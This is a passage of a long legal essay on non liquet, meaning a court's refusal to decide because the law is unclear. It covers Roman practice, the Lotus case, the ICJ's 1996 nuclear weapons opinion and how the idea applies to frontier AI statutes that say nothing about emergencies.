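# Whether frontier AI law should leave extreme cases open, as the International Court of Justice did for nuclear self-defence

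## What does it mean for the law to leave a case open?

A *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear") is a court's finding that it cannot say what the law requires on the question before it. Such findings are very rare, and lawyers disagree about whether courts may make them. The usual modern example is a 1996 advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a question from a UN body, in which the International Court of Justice did not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake.

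Legislators who write rules for the most capable AI systems face a related choice. A government might one day claim that breaking an AI safety rule is the only way to prevent the country's destruction. Legislators can write down in advance what happens then, or leave the case out. The literature on non liquet deals with states and international courts, so some of its concepts need care when applied to AI statutes.

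### The Roman verdict and the modern refusal

The phrase *non liquet* comes from Roman trials. According to the entry *Judex* in Smith's 1871 dictionary of antiquities, each juror in a criminal trial had three tablets, one for acquittal, one for condemnation and one for non liquet, and a result of doubt sent the matter back for further investigation. An extortion statute of 123–122 BC, translated in *Acilian Law on the Right to Recovery of Property Officially Extorted* (Johnson, Coleman-Norton and Bourne 1961), instead gave each juror a single ballot with A (acquit) on one side and C (condemn) on the other, and he rubbed out one letter. If more than a third of the jurors reported before voting that the case was not proved, the presiding magistrate set a date to try it again. A juror who refused a verdict more than twice in the same case owed 10,000 sesterces for each further refusal.

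The Roman writer Aulus Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), described a case he left undecided as a judge. A man of excellent reputation claimed repayment from a known liar, but had no documents or witnesses. Gellius's friends told him to acquit. The philosopher Favorinus told him to follow an old custom recorded by Cato, under which a judge without evidence believes the better man, or the defendant if the two are equally good or equally bad. Gellius did not follow the custom because he felt too young to condemn anyone on character, but he could not bring himself to acquit either. He swore that the matter was not clear to him (*non liquet*), which released him from deciding.

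Only Gellius was in doubt, and his doubt was about the facts. *Non Liquet*, a 1974 article in the *Israel Law Review*, quotes the legal scholar Julius Stone, who pointed out that the Roman phrase meant either a postponement or one member of the tribunal standing aside, whereas the modern refusal is "both absolute and institutional". The article also distinguishes three reasons a judge might want to refuse to decide: the facts are unclear, the judge cannot determine which norm applies, or no norm exists. The modern debate is mostly about doubt over the law.

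### Neighbouring terms

Non liquet is easy to confuse with several other terms lawyers use for cases that the law does not settle in advance. The examples in the table come from an imaginary statute on training AI models.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | A question within the reach of a body of law that none of its specific rules answers | The statute regulates how companies train models and has no rule on publishing them |
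| Vague rule | A rule that applies, but with a blurred edge | Companies need approval for "very large" training runs |
| Exclusion | A provision that places a class of activity outside the law altogether | The statute does not apply to national defence |
| Delegated discretion | A provision that leaves the decision to a named official or body | The minister may permit a run in an emergency |
| Refusal of jurisdiction | A court declines to take the question | The judges hold that the matter is not one for a court |
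| Non liquet | A court takes the question and finds that it cannot say what the law requires | The judges hear the case and declare that they cannot tell whether the run was lawful |

Gaps in the law and non liquet can occur without each other. *Non Liquet* cites the French jurist Paul Reuter for the point that a court can reach a non liquet where the law has no gap. It is much more common for a court to find a gap and still decide the case, and Morita (2017) collects examples in *The Issue of Lacunae in International Law and Non Liquet Revisited*. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the United States complained that sulphur dioxide from a Canadian smelter was damaging land in the state of Washington. The arbitrators could find no earlier international case on air pollution, so they filled the gap by borrowing from the US Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states. They held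 that no country may let fumes from its territory do serious and clearly proven injury in another.

A vague rule differs from an open case because there is still a rule to apply. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that every legal rule has a stable core of meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of uncertainty", in which whoever applies the rule has some discretion. Meier (2021), in *Indeterminacy of International Law?*, describes this as the most common view and adds that, on this view, limited discretion does not make the law less legitimate. Deciding whether a particular training run counts as "very large" is an ordinary task for a judge.

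Albania and France argued that the International Court of Justice had no jurisdiction to give its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, because international law did not regulate such declarations. The Court disagreed, holding that whether an act is compatible with international law "certainly appears to be a legal question", even if it turns out that no rule forbids the act. *Silence in International Law* (Quane, 2014) uses the case to distinguish the different things people mean when they call the law silent. Quane concludes that denying jurisdiction is not a credible response to silence, which seems right, since nearly any dispute can be framed as a question about compatibility with the law.

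It is harder to say when a silence amounts to a gap. The international lawyer Jörg Kammerhofer, whose argument Quane reports, uses the example of sharpening a pencil. International law has no rule about it, and nobody thinks one is missing. Calling a silence a gap *in the law* means holding that the law ought to cover the matter, and the existing rules cannot supply that judgement. Lawmakers may not have foreseen the case, or they may have foreseen it and chosen not to regulate it. Quane adds that a rule may be about to form, in which case looking at the law at a single moment is misleading. AI law is a young field, so an omission in one year's statute may only mean that the drafters had not got to it.

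### The *Lotus* case and closing rules

A legal system may have a closing rule, which is a general rule that settles how the law treats acts that no specific rule covers. A permissive closing rule allows whatever the law does not prohibit, and a prohibitive one forbids whatever the law does not allow. The standard source for the permissive kind is a shipping case.

On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and the *Boz-Kourt*'s captain. A criminal court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

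France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction over a foreigner for an act on a foreign ship. Turkey argued that it needed no such rule, as long as none prohibited it from acting. In 1927 the Court sided with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, and so "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". It then examined France's arguments and the precedents and found no prohibition. The judges split evenly, and the President's casting vote decided the case. But Judge Moore, who dissented on a point about the Turkish penal code, agreed with the Court that no rule reserved such prosecutions to the ship's own country, and he counted seven judges to five on that question.

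The judgment contains both a permissive rule and a prohibitive one, though most readers take it to stand for the permissive rule. A state may act within its own borders unless a rule prohibits it, but the Court also held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. A legal system can thus have different closing rules for different kinds of conduct, and a legislature can adopt one for dangerous technology without applying it to everything else.

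The permissive rule had critics from the start. Judge Loder, dissenting, objected to the idea that in international law "every door is open unless it is closed". According to Quane, Judge Nyholm complained that the majority had turned the fact that nobody had prosecuted or protested into a legal principle that states are free, without showing where the principle came from. Serdy (2026) finds that the judgment still meets near-universal disapproval.

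A closing rule, under which the law permits whatever it does not prohibit, gives every act a legal status, but it still leaves gaps where no one has written a specific rule. The *Lotus* judges wrote of "lacunae" in the law of jurisdiction, which governments were trying to fill by treaty because states had taken different approaches that conflicted. No one had considered collisions at sea and written a rule for them. States eventually agreed on one that was the opposite of the *Lotus* result. Article 97 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows only the ship's flag state and the accused's own state to bring criminal proceedings over a collision on the high seas.

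There is also a logical objection to assuming that every legal system contains a closing rule. As *Mind the (Legal) Gap* recounts, the philosophers of law Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin showed that the principle "what is not forbidden is permitted" cannot prove every legal order complete, because "permitted" can mean two things. If it means only that the system contains no prohibition, the principle reduces to "what is not forbidden is not forbidden", which is true of any set of rules and closes no gaps. If it means that the system contains a norm allowing the act, the principle does close the system, but it is then a norm like any other, and somebody has to show that this particular system includes it. Quane similarly distinguishes a *factual* permission, where the law is absent, from a *legal* one. A company with a legal permission can point to a rule in its favour, while a company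 with a factual permission can only observe that nobody has yet written a rule against it.

Quane also doubts that the permissive rule, understood as a legal permission, extends to anyone other than states, because it rests on state sovereignty, which companies lack. Domestic law often allows private persons to do whatever it does not prohibit, but on the ground of individual liberty. It commonly requires officials to have a legal basis before they act. An AI emergency could easily involve a company and a government at once.

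### Legislatures and courts

The phrase "the law leaves the case open" can refer to a legislature or a court. A legislature can leave a matter out of a statute without saying so, perhaps because it did not foresee the case, could not agree on it, or preferred that someone else deal with it. Once a case reaches a court, however, the court must decide it or openly refuse to. Some legal systems forbid refusal. *Non Liquet* notes that under the French Civil Code, a judge who declines to decide because the law is "silent, obscure or insufficient" may be prosecuted for denial of justice. The rule allows for gaps in legislation and makes judges responsible for dealing with them.

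In an ordinary lawsuit, the defendant wins if the claimant can show no rule that supports the claim. An advisory opinion has no defendant, so a court that finds no answer in the law has no default ruling to fall back on. Criminal trials, like lawsuits, end in a decision. If prosecutors charge a company with an illegal training run, the court will convict or acquit. If an AI statute left a case open, a domestic court would therefore probably decide it rather than declare a non liquet, but the decision would come after the event and from judges rather than legislators. Before then, the government and the company would have had to interpret the statute's silence for themselves, each with a strong interest in the answer.

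### Training runs, releases and an example

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Laws usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue, or what the model can do in tests. A training run produces such a model by using large numbers of specialised chips to process data over weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it behaves. A release makes the model available outside the company.

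A company can release a model by selling access to it or by publishing its weights. If it sells access and keeps the weights on its own servers, it can change the model or switch it off should the release prove to be a mistake. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run the model on their own hardware and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Publication is irreversible in the sense that these copies keep working even if the company deletes the original. A training run can still be reversed, because the company can stop it and delete the weights, provided nobody has stolen or used them in the meantime.

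Suppose a country's statute forbids anyone to train a model above a certain capability threshold without a regulator's approval, and makes no provision for emergencies. The government comes to believe that within weeks a rival state will have an AI system that can disable the country's power grid and defences. It asks a company to start an unapproved training run above the threshold, hoping to have a response in time. In another version, the company already has a model that is good at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The government asks it to publish the weights so that every power company and hospital can run the model on its own systems, although the rival could then download it too.

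The statute's silence means different things in the two versions. The request to train falls under a prohibition that, on a plain reading, applies even in an emergency. Hersch Lauterpacht, the best-known defender of the view that international law is complete, used the term gap "improperly so-called" for cases like this, where a rule exists but its result offends against peace or moral propriety, as Quane records. Calling it a real gap requires arguing that the legislature never meant the ban to reach such a case, or that some general doctrine, such as a defence of necessity, makes an exception the statute does not mention. The request to publish is closer to a true gap, since a ban on training has no rule about release, and the country's closing rule would matter a great deal there.

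Both versions also leave it uncertain whether the rival is weeks away, as the government believes. No reading of the statute can settle this, and the statute does not name anyone to check. Gellius was troubled by the same kind of doubt.

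## What did the International Court of Justice refuse to decide in 1996?

On 15 December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether "the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance" was permitted under international law. Fourteen judges heard the case, and on 8 July 1996 the Court replied but left part of the question unanswered, citing doubts about both the law and the facts.

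*Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (Guillaume, 1996) traces the General Assembly's request to the World Court Project, a campaign that an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear arms launched with other groups in 1992. Guillaume wondered whether the Court should treat the request as the Assembly's own, but did not pursue the point because no state had raised it. The World Health Organization had sent a similar question about the use of nuclear weapons in war, but the Court declined to answer it for lack of jurisdiction.

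Twenty-eight states filed written statements. The United States called the question "vague and abstract" and warned that an opinion might undermine progress on nuclear weapons elsewhere. Some states argued that the Court could answer only by making new law. The judges decided to answer, by thirteen votes to one. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), they replied to the lawmaking objection that the Court "states the existing law and does not legislate", and that the objection wrongly assumed existing law had no relevant rules. They added that whether they could give "a complete answer" was a separate matter. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, Higgins agreed that the Court had to reply, but found it inconsistent to reject all these objections and then plead uncertainty on the key issue.

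Some states objected to the word "permitted" in the question put to the Court because it suggested that they needed a rule authorising them to use nuclear weapons. They cited the *Lotus* case, under which states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The Court declined to choose a default rule for cases the law leaves unsettled. The nuclear-weapon states before it accepted, or did not dispute, that humanitarian law restricted them, so the judges thought that the burden of proof made little difference. That reasoning holds only as long as humanitarian law supplies an answer.

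### From the Charter to the laws of war

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. The state must immediately report the measures it takes to the Security Council, which keeps its power to act. Neither article mentions particular weapons. Customary law adds that force in self-defence must be necessary to respond to the attack and proportional to it. The Court declined to say that proportionality rules out nuclear weapons in every case, although it told states to bear in mind their "profound risks". It also said that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be illegal.

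A state that meets all these conditions must also obey the law of armed conflict, as the Court held in paragraph 42 for proportionate uses of force in self-defence. For example, a country defending itself against an invasion may not bomb the invader's hospitals. Lawyers distinguish the law on whether a state may fight (*jus ad bellum*) from the law on how it fights (*jus in bello*).

The judges then looked for a rule about nuclear weapons in particular. In paragraph 52 they found that no treaty or custom specifically authorises their use, and that states need no such authorisation, because the law makes weapons illegal by prohibiting them. They therefore looked for a prohibition. Treaties of 1899, 1907 and 1925 ban poison and asphyxiating gases, but states had understood them to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. Biological and chemical weapons are each banned by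 a separate convention. The nuclear treaties limit the possession, deployment and testing of the weapons, and the Court thought they might foreshadow a general ban without amounting to one. Even when the nuclear powers promised Latin American states, under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, not to use the weapons against them, they reserved the right to use them in certain circumstances, and the treaty's parties did not object.

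The Court found no prohibition in customary law either. A customary rule requires state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires that practice. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but defenders of the weapons said this was only because circumstances that might justify their use had fortunately not arisen. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared their use illegal, but substantial numbers of states had voted against these resolutions or abstained. The Court also noted that the Assembly had relied on general rules of war in the first resolution, from 1961, which would have been unnecessary if a specific ban had existed. In paragraph 73, it concluded that the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence", the policy of discouraging attack by being ready to retaliate with nuclear weapons, was hindering the emergence of a customary ban.

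The Court then turned to the general law of armed conflict, known as humanitarian law. Armies may never target civilians or use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and they may not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. Most of these rules predate nuclear weapons, but in paragraphs 85 to 87 the Court held, and no state had disputed, that they apply to nuclear weapons, as they do to future weapons. The Court cited the Martens Clause, an 1899 formula for cases that no treaty covers.

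States disagreed about whether any use of nuclear weapons could comply with humanitarian law. Britain suggested that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. Other governments replied that no nuclear weapon could ever comply. The Court accepted neither view. It said that the defenders of limited use had not specified when it would be justified, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. But it also said, in paragraph 95, that although nuclear use "seems scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, it could not be certain that such use would break that law in every circumstance.

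In paragraph 96 of the advisory opinion, the judges wrote that they could not "lose sight of the fundamental right of every State to survival", and thus of its right to self-defence when that survival is at stake. They also said they could not ignore the policy of deterrence or the reservations the nuclear powers had attached to their promises. They did not explain whether or how a threat to a state's survival relaxes the rules on civilians and suffering. In paragraph 97 they said they could not decide definitively whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its own survival was at stake. Fleischhauer voted for this result but complained in *Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer* (1996) that the reasoning behind it was not very clear.

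### The votes

The Court's formal answers are in paragraph 105.

| Part | What the Court decided | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To answer the request | 13–1 |
| 2A | No treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| 2B | No treaty or custom contains a comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons "as such" | 11–3 |
| 2C | A nuclear threat or use that breaches Article 2(4) and fails the requirements of Article 51 is unlawful | Unanimous |
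| 2D | A nuclear threat or use should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| 2E | A nuclear threat or use would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot conclude whether it would be lawful when a state's survival is at stake | 7–7, with the President's casting vote in favour |
| 2F | States must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

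Judge Oda cast the vote against answering at all. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma opposed 2B.

President Bedjaoui and Judges Ranjeva, Herczegh, Shi, Fleischhauer, Vereshchetin and Ferrari Bravo voted for 2E. Vice-President Schwebel and Judges Oda, Guillaume, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma and Higgins voted against. This made a seven-to-seven tie, so Bedjaoui used the casting vote that the Court's Statute gives the President. Bedjaoui (1996) wrote in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* that he very rarely explained himself, but that having to use the casting vote was exceptional enough to make him do so.

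The seven judges who voted against 2E had different reasons. Weeramantry, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, held that any threat or use of nuclear weapons is illegal in any circumstances. Koroma also thought every use unlawful, according to the summaries of the individual opinions in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). Shahabuddeen, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, agreed with the first half of 2E, apart from the word "generally", but the judges could not vote on the halves separately. Schwebel (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, took the opposite view to Weeramantry and Koroma, that some uses could be lawful, and so did Guillaume. Higgins objected to the Court's refusal to decide and to the lack of reasoning behind the first half. Oda took the equivocation in 2E as proof that the Court should have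 stayed out of the matter. If Bedjaoui had voted the other way, 2E would have failed, and its opponents had no agreed text to replace it.

IPPNW (2023), the physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, says the Court was "in effect, ten to four" for general illegality. It reaches ten by adding the three judges who wanted a complete ban to the seven who voted for 2E. That count is fair for the first half of 2E, though perhaps too low, because Schwebel called that half "not unreasonable" and Guillaume would have said that nuclear weapons comply with the law only in certain extreme cases.

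The ten judges disagreed about those extreme cases. Fleischhauer thought nuclear weapons could be a lawful last resort. Ferrari Bravo believed that a prohibition dating from 1946 was still in force, although deterrence had stopped it from developing. Shi denied that deterrence had any legal value in forming customary law. Herczegh thought the opinion could have summarised the law more accurately, but voted for it because he did not want to dissociate himself from its many other conclusions. Ranjeva hoped that no court would ever have to decide a case of the kind described in the second half.

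All fourteen judges wrote individually, so *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* distinguishes the points on which the Court was united from the narrow majority on 2E. The unanimous parts carry much more authority, but they don't answer the General Assembly's question. They require states to comply with self-defence law and humanitarian law without settling whether any use of nuclear weapons can comply with both.

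### The wording of 2E

The Court gave two grounds for its refusal, "the current state of international law" and "the elements of fact at its disposal".

The facts in doubt seem to be those in paragraph 94: whether limited nuclear use is feasible, when it would be justified, and whether it would escalate. But the judges had already decided not to look into much of this. In paragraph 15 they said they did not necessarily have to study different types of nuclear weapon or weigh complex technical evidence. In paragraph 43 they declined to ask whether any tactical weapon was precise enough to limit the risks. A court may reasonably avoid such questions, especially when it is not judging a particular attack, but part of the factual uncertainty then results from its own choice.

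The Court's legal basis for refusing to decide puzzled Judge Higgins. The Court hoped for complete nuclear disarmament, but she argued that the absence of a total ban could not mean the law gave no guidance on self-defence, since international law does not consist only of total bans. She described self-defence as one of the most developed areas of international law, and humanitarian law as very well developed too. If the judges meant that the two were in tension, they did not say so in paragraph 2E.

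The word "generally" is no clearer. Higgins asked whether it meant most uses, most types of nuclear weapon, or that the rules of war cannot be met, with some exceptions. It might even mean that an act of extreme self-defence, if lawful, would satisfy humanitarian law for that reason. The Court did not choose between these readings, which differ a great deal in practice. If "generally" refers to types of weapon, a government would need to show that it had the right kind, whereas under the last reading it would need to show only that its situation was desperate enough.

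The phrase "the very survival of a State" is also ambiguous. In paragraph 97 the judges had written of a state using nuclear weapons when "its very survival" was at stake, which suggests the user's own survival. In 2E they wrote "a State", which could also cover an ally. Fleischhauer read it that way, and had in mind a nuclear power defending an ally that has no nuclear weapons. This matters because several nuclear powers promise to protect their allies. The Court did not define "survival" either. It could refer to the lives of a population, a state's independence, or merely the government in power.

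Paragraph 97 covers only the *use* of nuclear weapons, whereas 2E covers "the threat or use". Because the Court had held that threatening an illegal use is also illegal, including threats extends the doubt to deterrence, which some governments practise every day. The judges had said in paragraph 67 that they did not intend to pronounce on deterrence.

### Rival readings

Higgins regarded the second half of 2E as a true non liquet, and *A non liquet on nuclear weapons* (2010) uses the same term in its title. She reasoned that the Court could hardly have been unsure whether a use of nuclear weapons was lawful if it met the conditions of self-defence and complied with humanitarian law. The refusal must therefore concern uses that break humanitarian law, leaving open whether extreme self-defence could make them lawful anyway. No nuclear-weapon state had claimed that it could. They had all accepted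 that they must obey both the law of self-defence and humanitarian law.

Higgins's reading fits the order of the passage better than the alternative, that the judges doubted only whether any nuclear weapon could comply with humanitarian law in an emergency. They had already expressed that doubt in paragraph 95, without mentioning survival, and they began paragraph 96 with "Furthermore". But if Higgins is right, the judges may have endorsed two inconsistent propositions, because the Court had just held unanimously, in 2D, that nuclear weapons should comply with the law of armed conflict.

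Guillaume read the same words as permission. He argued that if the Court could not say whether extreme use was lawful, the law gave states no guide, and that without one sovereign states "remain free to act as they intend". He relied on *Lotus* and on the Court's finding in paragraph 52 that weapons are illegal only when a rule prohibits them. He added that no legal system could deprive one of its subjects of the right to defend its existence. In his view, 2E therefore recognised the legality of deterrence "implicitly but necessarily". He voted against 2E because he wanted the Court to recognise this openly, but called his opinion separate rather than dissenting because he thought the Court had done so by implication.

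The first step is weak because it treats a court's inability to tell whether a prohibition applies as a finding that none exists. The Court held that humanitarian law applied and that nuclear use seemed scarcely reconcilable with it, but could not tell whether use was prohibited. Bedjaoui, whose vote carried the paragraph, rejected any suggestion that the Court was "leaving the door ajar" to legality. He said the *Lotus* judges had allowed the conduct before them because they found no reason to prohibit it, whereas his own Court could neither allow nor prohibit nuclear use. He added that conduct is not authorised merely because nothing expressly prohibits it. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, unless he meant that general rules can forbid what no specific rule mentions.

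Some readers have instead taken the opinion as a ban on nuclear weapons. Hunt begins an article on it by saying that the Court had "banned the bomb". The text gives this reading more support than that phrase suggests. The Court called the basic humanitarian rules "intransgressible", required self-defence to comply with them, and said that a weapon already unlawful in itself does not become lawful because a state uses it for a legitimate purpose. On those premises, even a state whose survival was at stake would have no exemption. Ranjeva came close to this view when he stressed that the Court had not upheld an exception for extreme self-defence.

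But the Court also refused to find that using nuclear weapons would break humanitarian law in every circumstance, and eleven judges found no comprehensive ban on them. The second half of paragraph 2E, which leaves open extreme cases of self-defence, would be pointless if their use were always unlawful. Judges Weeramantry and Koroma wanted the Court to rule that it was, and voted against the paragraph because the Court did not.

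A more modest reading, that the judges lacked facts, only partly explains the refusal. No government had described a real attack, target or weapon, so perhaps nobody could have answered. This reading explains paragraph 94 quite well, but not why 2E mentions the state of the law, and Higgins rejected it for that reason. Even without facts, the Court could have given a conditional answer. It could have set out what a state would have to prove before a nuclear strike was lawful, or held that no proof would suffice, and left the facts of a particular war for later. It did much the same in 2C, when it laid down the requirements of self-defence without deciding whether any actual use would meet them.

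Fleischhauer explained more fully that nuclear weapons put humanitarian law and the right of self-defence "in sharp opposition". In his view, the two have equal rank and no rule gives either priority. Prohibiting nuclear weapons in every circumstance would put humanitarian law first, and might amount to denying self-defence to a state with no other means left. On this reading, the Court stopped because the law contained two answers and no way to choose between them. This explains paragraph 96 better than the other readings do. Bedjaoui also wrote of a "head-on collision" of fundamental principles, though he drew a different lesson from it.

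The two rules do not necessarily conflict. Under paragraph 42 a state must satisfy both, so a forbidden method of fighting stays forbidden even when the cause is just. Guillaume noted that every state before the Court had treated the rules as independent in its arguments. Higgins went further and called the supposed tension a "false dichotomy", because states that accepted deterrence presumably believed it also complied with humanitarian law. In any case, she wrote, international law contains many competing norms, such as the ban on force and the right to use force in self-defence, and it is the role of judges to decide which applies.

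Fleischhauer resolved the conflict himself by looking for the "smallest common denominator" of the two sets of rules. He concluded that nuclear weapons could be justified as a last resort against an attack threatening a state's existence, provided that the ordinary conditions of self-defence were met. He called the margin for this "extremely narrow". His formula gives self-defence priority in the one case where the rules conflict, so it is not really a compromise. His colleagues did not adopt it in 2E. The text of 2E fits best with a non liquet that the majority reached because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that two fundamental rules conflicted. Deriving either Guillaume's permission or Hunt's ban from that text requires a further premise that the Court did not supply.

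### Should the judges have answered?

*Declaration of Judge Vereshchetin* (Vereshchetin, 1996) gives the most developed defence of the refusal. Vereshchetin pointed out that most of the debate about non liquet concerns lawsuits in which a court must settle a dispute between two parties, whereas here the General Assembly wanted advice on the law as it stood. Several of the states that most wanted a ban had also insisted that the Court should not legislate. He argued that if the law had a gap, the judges should report it and leave states to fill it.

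Vereshchetin accepted that the Court could have deduced a complete ban from existing principles, but he questioned how much authority such a rule would have when states were so fundamentally divided. States had banned biological and chemical weapons by treaty, and he thought a nuclear ban should come about in the same way. He also quoted Hersch Lauterpacht, usually an opponent of non liquet, who had accepted that an advisory opinion's apparent indecision can sometimes be better than "a deceptive clarity". Vereshchetin wrote that the total prohibition was incomplete because many states objected to it, and that the Court could not complete it for them.

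This is a good argument against inventing a treaty-like ban, but a less persuasive reason for not applying the rules that already existed. Higgins answered that judges' work is to take broad principles, work out their meaning and apply them to a particular case, in advisory proceedings as much as in lawsuits. She thought the Court had not done this. For instance, it never asked in detail how much harm to civilians could be proportionate to the destruction of a military target, or what military need could justify the suffering a nuclear weapon causes to soldiers. She provisionally concluded that only preventing something like the obliteration of a state, or vast suffering among its people, could conceivably justify such harm. She also called non liquet "no part of the Court's jurisprudence".

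Schwebel was blunter, calling the refusal "an astounding conclusion". He thought the judges would have done better to give no opinion at all. He argued that the drafters of the Court's Statute had meant to prevent a non liquet, and he worked through cases to try to show that the question had answers. He thought firing large numbers of nuclear weapons at cities could not be lawful. Using a nuclear depth-charge against a submarine about to launch nuclear missiles might well be lawful, since it would cause no immediate civilian casualties and the missiles would do far more damage. A nuclear strike on an enemy army in a desert fell somewhere in between.

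Schwebel's main example of a lawful threat came from the Gulf War. In January 1991 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, against using chemical or biological weapons, and deliberately left the impression that the United States might reply with tactical nuclear ones. Aziz later told Rolf Ekeus, the UN's chief weapons inspector, that Iraq had taken this as a nuclear threat and held back. Schwebel called the threat "eminently lawful" and "intensely desirable", though he also reported Ekeus's warning to be careful about believing Aziz. The example does not fit 2E easily, because the warning protected coalition troops and the survival of the United States was not in danger. Iraq had annexed Kuwait, but the case falls within the extreme circumstance only if "a State" is read in its broad sense.

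Schwebel's cases show that a court can say something useful about extreme uses without ruling on all of them. But they leave out much of the difficulty, because the submarine is at sea, away from civilians, and the damage it is about to do is known. A government that fears for its survival may have to consider targets near civilians without knowing what damage the enemy is about to do.

Shahabuddeen tried to prove that an answer had to exist. He reasoned that since 1945 the nuclear powers had blocked any new custom banning the weapons, and their opponents had blocked any new custom allowing them. The law must therefore be the same as it was at the start of the nuclear age, when a prohibition either existed or did not. If he is right, Bedjaoui was wrong to describe the law as in transition, with the old rule already gone and the new one not yet formed. This argument does not by itself show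 which answer is correct, so Shahabuddeen also relied on the purpose of law. He wrote that a legal system exists to preserve human beings and their civilisation, and that a state would need positive authorisation for an act with such global implications, but he found no such authorisation.

He also worried about how governments would use the refusal. Anyone who read it alongside the usual understanding of *Lotus* might infer that using nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful and that each state could decide when. Guillaume had drawn much the same inference and welcomed it.

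Two judges on opposite sides wrote of suicide. Fleischhauer thought that every legal system might contain a principle against demanding the suicide of one of its subjects. Weeramantry argued that no credible legal system could contain a rule permitting an act that might destroy the civilisation to which it belonged, and that such a rule would suit only a suicide club. Both thought that law should not require destruction, but Fleischhauer was concerned with the destruction of a state and Weeramantry with that of a civilisation. Bedjaoui saw the same problem, and thought it foolhardy to put a state's survival above mankind's without hesitation. But he did not turn this into an order of priority, which would have given the Court a way to decide.

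Weeramantry also argued that radiation is a poison, so the old bans on poisonous weapons cover it. The majority had rejected this argument. He added that nuclear weapons violate the rules on civilians, neutral states and the environment. Koroma likewise thought the law was ample and precise, and found the supposed gap "entirely unpersuasive".

Koroma also complained that the Court had changed the question from the legality of nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly had asked about, to the survival of a state. He feared that states inclined to use the weapons would then judge for themselves whether they lawfully could. Lawyers call an exception self-judging when the party relying on it also decides whether its conditions are met. The Court did not say that 2E was self-judging, but it named nobody else to decide. Article 51 requires a state to report its self-defence to the Security Council,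 but only after it has acted, and each of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a veto there.

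## Are courts allowed to refuse to decide?

Judges Higgins and Schwebel believed that the Court broke a rule in 1996 by declining to answer. Many countries forbid their judges to refuse to decide a case because the law is unclear, and tribunals that settle disputes between states have nearly always behaved as if the same rule bound them. But the Court's Statute does not contain the rule, and lawyers have argued for about a century over whether it exists in international law.

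### From national codes to arbitration

The best-known rule against refusing to decide is Article 4 of the French Civil Code, on denial of justice, which appears in its 1803 wording in Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024). Article 5 bars judges from deciding a case by laying down a general rule, so they have to find an answer for the parties without making law for anyone else.

Swiss legislators were more open about courts making rules to fill gaps in the law. Under Article 1 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a court that finds no applicable provision applies custom. If there is no custom either, it applies the rule it would make as legislator, and it must follow established doctrine and case law in doing so.

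In both countries, parliament can overturn a judge's rule. States that take a dispute to arbitration have no parliament above them, but international lawyers still tried to apply the ban to arbitration. In 1875 the Institut de Droit International, an association of scholars, adopted draft rules for arbitration. Article 19, which Morita quotes in French, barred tribunals from refusing to rule on the pretext that they knew too little about the facts or the legal principles. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included a similar ban in Article 11 of its *Model Rules on Arbitral Procedure* (1958). It says a tribunal may not declare a non liquet because the law is silent or obscure, but it does not mention the facts. Under that rule, the Court could not have relied on the state of the law in 1996, but it could still have relied on its other ground, a lack of facts.

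The preamble to the model rules makes them binding only on states that agree to use them. The Commission had first drafted a convention, but the General Assembly rejected it. Wang, in *The Origins and Operation of the General Principles of Law*, quotes India's objection that it was "fraught with grave risks" to extend to arbitration between states the ban on non liquet, a refusal to decide because the law is silent or unclear. Wang describes the convention on disputes between states and foreign investors, which contains the ban, as a rare exception. The rules of most international courts neither allow nor forbid a non liquet.

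### The compromise of 1920

In 1920 the League of Nations asked a committee of jurists to plan the Permanent Court of International Justice. *Article 38* (Pellet and Müller, 2019) describes how the committee, which drafted the Court's Statute, easily agreed that the new court should apply treaties and custom, but divided over what it should do when neither settled a case.

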